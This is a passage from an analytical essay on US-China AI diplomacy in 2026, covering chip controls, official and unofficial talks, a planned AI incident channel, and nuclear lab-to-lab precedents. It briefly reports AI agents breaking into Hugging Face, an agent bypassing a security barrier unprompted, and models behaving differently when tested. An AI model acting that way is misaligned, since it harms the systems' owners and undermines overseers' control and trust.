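Two weeks before Amodei's announcement, Washington sent a less friendly signal by tightening its chip controls the day before Trump was due at the summit in Shenzhen. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

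Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks it equally likely that Washington meant the rule as pressure on Xi and that it grew out of the scandal at Nvidia. If it was pressure, the chance of its appearing just before the summit might be 60%. If the scandal was the cause, the analyst might think the date was mostly accidental and put the chance at 10%. Bayes' rule then makes deliberate pressure 86% likely:

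0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

An analyst who knew Washington better would take into account how fresh the scandal was and how openly the cabinet was quarrelling over it. A scandal could then easily have produced a rule that week, with a probability of perhaps 50%:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

Both analysts saw the same rule on the same day. The second could have read about the quarrel in American newspapers, but would still have had to judge whether the story was true or a convenient excuse. A well-placed contact can help with that kind of judgment.

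The rule also makes any American promise about chips harder to rely on. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. This discretion lets Washington adapt to new smuggling routes, but a buyer's access may then depend on who holds the office. Chinese officials might therefore give little weight to reassurances from the present secretary.

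### What proof gives away

Evidence that would convince a rival may also help it. An inspector who could confirm that an American model had no dangerous abilities might learn how to build a better one. A full count of American chips, meant to rule out a secret project, would also give an attacker a list of targets. CSET sees a general tension between transparency and both privacy and security, and advises governments to consider whether to reveal something, how, and through which channel.

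Some evidence is much safer to share than the rest. Larsen and Dean's figures would show how much computing power a company uses to develop new capabilities without describing its methods. A published rule that requires Congress to approve a first strike reveals no engineering details. But such evidence tends to be less conclusive, since a government could run a secret data centre that the published figures omit or ignore its own rule in a crisis.

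Improving security can also make restraint harder to prove. A developer that guards its models better is less likely to lose them to thieves or spies, which should reassure anyone who fears their misuse. But a foreign government that can no longer steal information about the developer's work will depend more on what the developer chooses to show it.

### Does reassurance reward a rival?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, in reply to the objection some Americans would raise that their country owes China no such reassurance and would be giving away an advantage for nothing. A preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won, so giving up the ability to destroy a rival could be worthwhile if that made war less likely. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States chose to design its nuclear forces for stability even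 though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

The reply is convincing for measures that require a country to give up little, such as instructing its AI models to respect sovereignty. These would be worth having even if the risk of war were small. The reply is weaker for measures that require a country to give up a lot, such as leaving chips under foreign control. Those would make sense only if an attack were a serious danger, and RAND's researchers think it isn't.

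Patell and Guest also leave a harder problem open. Once Washington had shown it could bind itself, rivals might demand promises about much more than their survival. China, for example, could ask it to promise not to use AI to defend Taiwan, and call that restraint too. Washington would have to decide in advance which promises it would make, and Beijing might take a refusal to go further as evidence of bad intentions.

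## What have US-China talks on AI achieved?

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models, while the Chinese sent mostly diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its chip controls. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. No second meeting took place while Biden was president.

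Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, the Washington think tank where he now works. He says nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork, so the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Hass was no longer in government by then, but the two official accounts of the meeting differ greatly, which supports his description.

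China's foreign ministry usually leads new talks with Washington, so the choice of Chinese delegates may show only how Beijing organises its work. An American might still take it as a sign that Beijing cared about chips and not about safety. The two bureaucracies also don't match well. In Washington, a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models. China divides similar work among its internet regulator, several ministries and state-backed laboratories. The body it set up in 2025 to deal with foreign AI safety institutes is a network of universities and research centres. An American engineer who asks to meet a Chinese counterpart might therefore be introduced to a diplomat, a regulator who approves chatbots, or a professor.

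### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi announced that their governments would resume official talks on AI after a two-year gap. Specialists disagreed about how much to expect. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published an assessment that the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework". The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Hass thought the two leaders had committed to showing some progress by September, when they were due to meet again, and urged officials to agree on an agenda before the talks began.

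Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Trade and AI were the main subjects, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The reference to trade consultations explains how Beijing could call it a first meeting two years after the Geneva talks. A different part of each government now handles the AI talks.

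This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, and their staffs know each other, since the New York meeting was the eighth round of their trade talks. Trade talks are also a proper place for China to raise its complaints about chips, which hindered the talks in Geneva. But neither man's department builds, tests or regulates AI models. And when AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chip controls, either government might hold back cooperation on safety to get something else it wants.

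Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments published slightly different versions of the agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version created a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while the Chinese version created an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his administration to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*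 (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Officials in both capitals presumably know that they mean the same thing, but a Chinese officer who reads that the channel is for "SI incidents" could reasonably think it excludes an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". After the meeting on 19 November, he announced the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives a long account of what he told CNBC but does not mention any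 exchange on testing, any session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel.

| Date | Place | Who led | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | White House and State Department officials; Chinese diplomats | Exchange of complaints and concerns, no second round |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | Decision to resume official talks |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He | First AI talks within the trade consultations; American proposal for incident notices |
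| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an AI incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Pledge on human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's account |

It is unclear whether the two governments have held the round of AI talks they promised for November. A photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have discussed AI at Shenzhen and counted that as the round, or they may have missed the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

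### What would set off an alert?

The AI incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far, but much of it has yet to be worked out. Bessent said in September that the governments still had to discuss protocols. He named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace, among the risks he wanted both sides to recognise, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

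The summer's best-known AI accident shows why these details matter. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts downloadable AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories must answer for what their agents do. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese company, the Treasury Department might learn of it from OpenAI, from another American agency, or from an angry complaint by He Lifeng. Washington could send a useful warning only in the first two cases.

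Other incidents would be even harder to classify. China would have had a strong interest in learning about the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, but the United States would have been very unlikely to report it. In practice, a channel for "serious AI incidents" might cover only those that neither government finds too embarrassing to disclose.

An alert channel also changes the meaning of silence. Return to the Chinese investigators who detect ten break-ins by American spies each year, along with some by stray AI agents. Suppose Washington warns Beijing about 80% of the accidents, and falsely labels 10% of its spying as accidental. If stray agents cause 30 break-ins a year, Washington sends 24 honest warnings and one false one. When a warning arrives, the chance that the break-in was deliberate is only 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. When no warning arrives, nine cases of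 spying and six accidents remain:

9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 60%

| Accidental break-ins each year | Chance of spying with no channel | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 56% | 98% |
| 30 | 25% | 4% | 60% |

An accident that Washington fails to report looks much worse to Beijing when the two governments have a working channel than it would without one, even if Washington never heard about the accident.

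This is more dangerous if the two governments put off defining what must be reported, because each could then misread the other's silence. Suppose Washington thinks the channel is only for disasters, and reports just three of the 30 accidents. The investigators could then infer almost nothing from silence, and should put the chance of spying at 9 ÷ (9 + 27), or 25%. If they wrongly believe that Washington reports 80% of accidents, they will put it at 60%.

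The United States and China tried something similar in September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and set up regular talks and a hotline for cyber incidents. Chinese hacking of American companies fell, but the security firm FireEye found that the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the hotline had not stopped the two governments from disagreeing about who was responsible for the hacking.

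Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with "selective sharing". In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report on a Brookings event in October, he suggests that the governments first share limited information about incidents, including some that are already public. This would let officials practise using the channel on cases where a lie would be easy to catch, and agree on what counts as an incident before a new one happens. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues for developing a habit of talking early. China has often left military hotlines unanswered, so routine calls may be more useful than a line reserved for emergencies.

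### Experts without governments

Private experts kept meeting while official talks stalled. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, has counted 12 of these dialogues.

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, one of the longest between the two countries on AI. The participants include former officials, retired officers and academics. Hass takes part for the American side, along with David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House. Xiao Qian is their counterpart at Tsinghua. Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not trust.

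The group has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. This is a small achievement, but misunderstandings over words can be serious, as with the Chinese term for AGI. Each side can use the glossary to check what the other's words usually mean, but not whether the speaker is sincere.

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together mainly scientists, from the United States, China and several other countries. Its best-known participants are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who teaches at Tsinghua. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The group has met since 2023 and ended its meetings with joint statements.

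The scientists agreed on a list of "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help substantially with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 urged developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

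These statements show that leading scientists in both countries share some fears about AI, which is evidence against the belief that Chinese experts dismiss its dangers. But the signatories chose to attend a meeting about safety, so they may not represent their colleagues, let alone their governments. Nobody has to obey the red lines, either. The attack on Hugging Face at least came close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks, two years after the scientists drew it.

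### Do the ideas reach officials?

Edelman gives the usual case for track two talks. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every problem, so outsiders can explore a proposal for them and find out where the other side might object. Officials can then adopt all or part of the idea if it looks promising, and each government can deny involvement if it fails.

Participants have several ways to pass on what they hear. Americans brief officials they know, and some later take government jobs. Chinese research institutes write reports for ministries and the Party leadership. Some Chinese participants are also close to policymakers. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has played a leading part in Tsinghua's dialogue with Brookings. Xue Lan, who signed the red lines in Beijing, has chaired an official committee of experts on AI governance.

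It is much harder to trace a policy to an idea from the unofficial talks. The strongest candidate is the pledge that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, had written jointly in 2020 about limits on AI in weapons. But the United States, Britain and France had already publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so American officials did not need a dialogue to suggest it. The talks may have helped more in Beijing, by letting Chinese experts check the idea for traps before their government had to respond, but the Chinese records that could confirm this are closed.

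The AI incident channel has a similar history. The scientists in Venice had called for joint preparation for emergencies two years earlier, and American think tanks had recommended ways of reporting incidents. Three days after Bessent made his proposal to He, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system. So many people have recommended the idea that it is hard to credit any one of them.

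The timing adds a little support. In July, Hass and Edelman said that AI-enabled cyberattacks, and biological attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups, worried both sides. By September, Bessent's list included non-state actors and cyber threats. The unofficial talks may have shown officials where agreement was possible, but the summer's accidents would probably have put cyberattacks on the list anyway.

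Officials also influence what experts can discuss. Chan thinks even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". A Chinese engineer who would have risked trouble by discussing an AI accident with Americans in 2025 can now point to an agreement that Xi approved. The official talks may at least make the unofficial ones more candid, though Beijing can withdraw its permission after the next dispute.

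### What have the two sides learned about each other?

Former American officials who take part in the talks say they learn something about Beijing's strengths and weaknesses. Edelman was struck to hear Chinese participants say that their government could not keep up with AI's development. Americans constantly make the same complaint, but he thinks it means more coming from Beijing. Although the Chinese government would have little reason to plant such a remark if it wanted to look strong, it would have a very good reason if it wanted to look harmless. Analysts should therefore look for other signs that Chinese regulators are struggling before relying on it.

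Critics reply that Chinese participants mostly repeat the official position. On 23 October Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and a member of the Party's Politburo, met two private Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman. Few unofficial visitors meet anyone so senior. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang told them the two countries had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop AI well and keep it under human control. Xi had said almost exactly the same thing publicly at the White House a month earlier. Wang may have been franker after the journalists left, but in the published account he only restated Xi's position.

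Access is a problem on the American side too. Hass and Edelman both worked for Obama, and the Trump administration may not be eager for their advice. A Chinese expert who explains Beijing's fears to them could wrongly assume that the message will reach the White House. Edelman concedes that unofficial talks can never offer better access than official ones.

The number of dialogues may also overstate how much each side is learning. If a few dozen people attend most of the 12 dialogues on Concordia's list, a government that hears the same reassurance through all 12 is hearing it mostly from the same small group.

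Official contact does not guarantee understanding either. On the morning of 24 September, four days after Treasury Secretary Bessent's talks with He, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood next to him and called for the two countries to manage AI together. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting new controls while his administration was privately proposing a formal channel. He may have misunderstood China's position, or he may have been reassuring American investors. A Chinese analyst would have had to decide whether to rely on the president or Bessent. In this case relying on Bessent would have been right, because the White House announced the channel the next night.

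The gap remained in November, when Euronews summed up the two leaders' messages at Shenzhen in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position also serves China's interests, because talking about safety in Washington helps China look like the responsible power, whether or not its leaders are worried about AI. In July Beijing launched an organisation for AI cooperation with 29 member countries, which it presents to developing nations as an alternative to dominance by a few American companies.

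### Is either side buying time?

Some American critics suspect that Beijing talks in order to delay. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) offers some support for this, concluding from the May summit that Xi appeared to want to prolong the trade truce, gaining "more time and strategic space" while discouraging new tariffs and export controls. Talks about AI could serve the same purpose if Washington held back export controls to protect the talks.

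If Beijing hoped that the talks would slow American policy down, they have not done so yet, as the new chip rule on the eve of the Shenzhen summit showed. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, but his stated reason was to preserve America's lead.

A China Daily editorial on 12 November made the opposite complaint, accusing Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The charge is easy to understand. In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen pledge, Bessent also said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He sees no contradiction, and there need not be one, because rivals can agree on precautions and still try to win. But a Chinese official who already believes that Washington wants to contain China could see the talks as a way to keep Beijing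 quiet until the American lead is secure.

Looking at what the governments do outside the meetings could test both suspicions. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. Yet Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered very few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. If he is right, China may have been asking mainly for better chips than the H200 or for an end to a policy it finds insulting, or it may just have wanted something to trade. An American who listened only to the request would probably overestimate how much China wanted the chips already on offer.

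Agreeing to talk is weak evidence of good intentions, since a government that only wanted to gain time would agree too. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary, says the dialogue can reduce misjudgement, and Bessent says it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but neither statement commits its side to anything, and either side could say the same without good intentions.

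A government would reveal more about its intentions if it used the channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other had not yet discovered. A government planning to pass off its spying as accidents could still make a few such reports, but a long record of them, later confirmed by the other side's own investigators, would be hard to fake. Neither government can build that record until the channel opens.

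### Working on safety side by side

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does not expect the talks to produce much formal cooperation soon. At the Brookings event in October, he said the best near-term outcome might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Engineers from the two countries could compare methods for testing whether people might lose control of a model, building secure test environments, and handling models that behave differently when they detect a test. Each country would apply what it learned to its own systems.

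This parallel approach avoids most of the problems of a treaty. Neither side has to admit inspectors to its data centres or trust the other to keep a promise. An American laboratory can test a Chinese method for containing AI agents and, if it works, benefit from it even when China's leaders are hostile. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that arms control was not a suitable model for AI, because the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thinks shared standards and guidelines are more realistic.

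Technical exchange has its own risks. A better test for dangerous abilities also helps a developer see which abilities a model has, and discussing how to contain agents can reveal what those agents can do. The two sides would have to choose subjects where the gain in safety clearly outweighs these risks. Secure test environments seem a good place to start, since a country that contains its own agents better also protects its rival from them.

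But governments learn little about each other's intentions from this kind of exchange. An aggressive government wants its AI to obey it at least as much as a peaceful one does, so both would be glad to discuss how to control AI. That shared interest makes the subject suitable for talks between rivals. It also means that years of good technical work could leave each government as unsure as before about what the other would do with an AI system that reliably followed orders.

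The exchange could still help test the American argument that safety rules would let China take the lead. Engineers who had compared tests with Chinese laboratories would know more about how seriously those laboratories take the dangers, at least for the systems the laboratories were willing to discuss. Abiri thinks the two governments should next use their official dialogue to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If each side described its rules in detail, outsiders could check whether companies followed them, whereas they cannot check a promise to keep AI under human control.

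## What could direct contact between AI laboratories add?

The engineers who test an AI model know more about the results than any official does, so each government might learn a good deal if those engineers could talk to their counterparts in the other country. American nuclear scientists held such talks during and after the Cold War, first with Soviet scientists and later with Chinese ones.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

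Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. Reagan administration officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and might be cheating with small ones, according to the memoir *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). That October Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed an unofficial network to detect nuclear explosions.

On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes how researchers from three American universities opened the first station, in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The permanent instruments were to sit in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and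 record the high frequencies that help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC expected them to detect explosions on the site as small as a few tons.

A government that was secretly testing would have been much less willing to allow such instruments in, so the offer was a credible signal, and some members of Congress took it as one. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year, though negotiators later dropped the measure.

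The Soviet Union set limits on this openness. In February 1987, after an American test, it prepared to resume its own testing and told the American monitors to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Associated Press report *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The monitors had known from the start that this would happen. Moscow let them check whether it was keeping its moratorium but would not let them measure its nuclear explosions.

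In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997), Velikhov recalled that he already had permission for the project after talking to Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the Soviet General Staff. Because the Soviet state had approved the scientists' work, Americans could learn about the state from it. The Soviets could infer much less about the American government from NRDC's friendliness. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, publicly criticised the project, and the administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if they also watched an American test. The seismologists did not get there until 1988.

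Velikhov later arranged visits to other suspicious sites. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall a 1987 trip to a giant radar in Siberia that Washington said violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The visitors concluded from its construction that it was meant to give early warning of an attack and could not direct a missile defence. They were right about its purpose, but two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar did violate the treaty. In 1989 a similar group visited a laser site that the Pentagon had linked to a secret Soviet missile defence programme, and found only low-powered lasers.

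Throughout these years the Soviet Union was also hiding its biological weapons programme. The scientists who showed Americans the truth about a radar knew nothing about the programme's laboratories, so they could not vouch for them.

### Weapons designers in Russia

In 1988 American and Soviet weapons scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Hecker (2017), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, writes that working side by side built trust. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the heads of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and its sister laboratory at Livermore. Hecker and five colleagues then flew to Sarov, a weapons city that Soviet maps had left out.

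The Americans found patriotic scientists who took the safety of their weapons seriously. The two sides drew up a long list of joint projects, but Hecker heard that White House staff had thrown their copy in the bin. The US energy secretary at first approved only basic science. The laboratories eventually cooperated on almost everything on the list, including protection against theft.

Hecker (2023) says in *Epilogue* that the United States and Russia each gained confidence in the safety and security of the other's stockpile. This confidence was mostly about competence and care. Washington most needed that reassurance in the 1990s, when it worried more about stolen Russian weapons than about a Russian attack. It did not help predict what Moscow would do with its army. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists.

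### What the Chinese told Los Alamos

The exchanges with China produced the clearest example of a laboratory scientist revealing a state's plans. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls meeting Du Xiangwan, a vice president of China's nuclear weapons academy, in Beijing in March 1994. Du was certain that China would sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, but only after a few more tests. China carried out those tests and signed in 1996. Du's prediction was more believable than a plain promise to sign because it included something the Americans didn't want to hear.

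Hecker returned that October with four colleagues and spent several days at the academy's main site. Their hosts spoke freely, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, and said they needed the remaining tests to make their weapons safer. They did not mention that the academy was carrying out a test that week. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since reported that the test of 7 October 1994 demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later helped China put several on one missile. According to Zhang, China did not claim to have demonstrated a major safety improvement, an explosive less likely to go off by accident, until July 1996. Safety was therefore only part of the reason for the tests, though the hosts had been truthful about what China would do.

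A formal programme began with a State Department letter in July 1994. It linked three American weapons laboratories with the Chinese academy and a civilian nuclear institute. Officials from six American agencies and offices supervised it, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998). Its main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998 of how to guard and account for nuclear material. The American embassy valued a 1997 workshop on export controls as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

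Both sides also had reason to fear spying. One Chinese institute refused to analyse seismic data from mining blasts with the Americans, in case the data helped them work out the power of past Chinese tests. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the United States did later estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely, using what American visitors had learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels. Of the five Americans who toured the test site in 1990, three were associated with intelligence work, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew only the other two were weapons scientists.

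In May 1999 the House Select Committee published the declassified Cox Report. Its chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) concluded that China had stolen secrets about all the most advanced American warheads. The chapter listed "extensive interactions" with American weapons scientists among China's methods, along with espionage and reading publications. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats had approved the full report unanimously, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*.

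A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that scientific contacts could be valuable.

*Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper defending the exchanges, says they had elaborate controls from the beginning. The dates support part of this defence. The programme's joint projects cannot have caused the leak, because they began only in 1997 and a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence of it in 1995. Earlier visits might have contributed, and nobody has proved where the leaked information came from.

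China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the report. When the two sides tried to resume contact a few years later, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons laboratories before China began its recent nuclear build-up. Russian weapons scientists could still learn about them because their exchanges with the Chinese academy continued.

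### What AI companies have now

The best-known meetings between American AI companies and Chinese experts took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions to discuss AI risks. A private mediation group arranged the talks. The report named no Chinese AI company among the participants, so these were not quite meetings between laboratories.

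Companies from both countries have also signed the same documents, which shows that they accept the same wording but does not require them to talk to each other. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that some corporate figures signed the red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. Zhipu was the only one from mainland China.

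American and Chinese engineers still meet at conferences, when they can get visas and permission to travel, and they read each other's papers. Americans can download and test the leading Chinese models, but Chinese engineers have less access to the leading American ones because some companies do not offer them in China.

No public record shows a standing channel through which an American and a Chinese AI developer warn each other of accidents, compare unpublished test results or check how the other applies its safety rules. American companies share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 without a Chinese partner. A private channel could exist, since the Geneva meetings stayed secret for months, but it would do little to change what the two governments believe if few people knew about it.

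### What an engineer could show

A diplomat can say that a Chinese laboratory tests its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but an engineer can explain which tasks the model attempted, how many tries it had, and what happened when the testers removed its safeguards. Another engineer can often tell from these details whether someone really ran the test.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes a similar argument for dialogue in general. Americans could not simply believe a Chinese official who claimed to take a risk seriously, but a long conversation would often reveal whether the other side had thought hard about it. Sheehan says this would build confidence in a rival's understanding, but does not expect it to build confidence in the rival's intentions. It could still matter, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's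 safety work will tend to assume there is none.

Engineers could also exchange incident reports. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer, the company that runs it has the agent's instructions and a record of its actions. Those files could show that someone gave the agent a harmless task and that it bypassed a security barrier without being told to. They would be far more persuasive than a statement from the Treasury Department, although a spy agency might be able to forge them.

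Outsiders find it hardest to learn whether a laboratory follows its own rules when doing so hurts its business. A visiting engineer could ask who has the power to stop a release, when that person last used it, and what the company lost as a result. A laboratory that had never delayed a release would struggle to invent a convincing example, particularly if the visitor could talk to several employees separately.

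Open-weight models let outsiders check a laboratory's candour. An American team could ask a Chinese laboratory how often its open-weight model gives dangerous help with biology, and then measure the rate itself. If the laboratory had understated the rate, the Americans would know to distrust what it said about its unpublished models. An accurate answer would reassure them only slightly, since a careful deceiver would tell the truth about anything it expected someone to check.

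### Law, secrets and copied models

American export law generally allows people to discuss published research, but an engineer may need a licence to explain unpublished details of a controlled technology to a foreigner, even in an office in California. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul promises, the Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. An American company that wanted to compare safety methods with Zhipu would now need legal advice. China's proposed export controls on AI technology could create similar problems for Chinese engineers.

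Competition law also constrains contact between laboratories, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Two companies would probably run little legal risk by comparing methods for testing models. But if they agreed to hold back new models until both had passed the tests, customers or regulators might accuse them of forming a cartel.

Safety discussions can also leak useful methods. Guest and Williams cite training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model easier to steer and therefore safer, but also more useful to whoever owns it. They suggest safer topics, such as how to organise outside audits or spot a model that is behaving abnormally. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth giving even to an adversary.

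Even a conversation that leaks no methods may reveal how advanced a laboratory is. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of AI races with different results on whether this is dangerous. In one, racers take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, while in the other, this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Engineers might therefore do better to discuss how they test before sharing their best scores.

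Companies have good reason to worry about theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The larger dispute that year was about distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek that month, and the White House accused Chinese companies more generally in April.

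The Chinese government called the White House's accusations groundless. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when reviewers for the journal *Nature* asked about its R1 model. The company denied deliberately training R1 on reasoning produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its training data from the web would have included some text written by AI. Defenders of the Chinese companies point out that distillation is a common technique and that American developers trained their own models on books without permission.

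Anthropic's figures are specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and supports tighter chip controls. Its account records could show who asked the questions, while the Chinese companies' training data could show what they did with the answers. An independent auditor could settle much of the dispute by examining both, but each side would have to give the auditor access to some of its most valuable files.

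The dispute makes contact harder, since few companies want to help one they believe is stealing from them. But it is weak evidence of China's intentions, because a company that wanted to sell a cheap chatbot and a state that wanted to dominate the world would both have reason to copy Claude.

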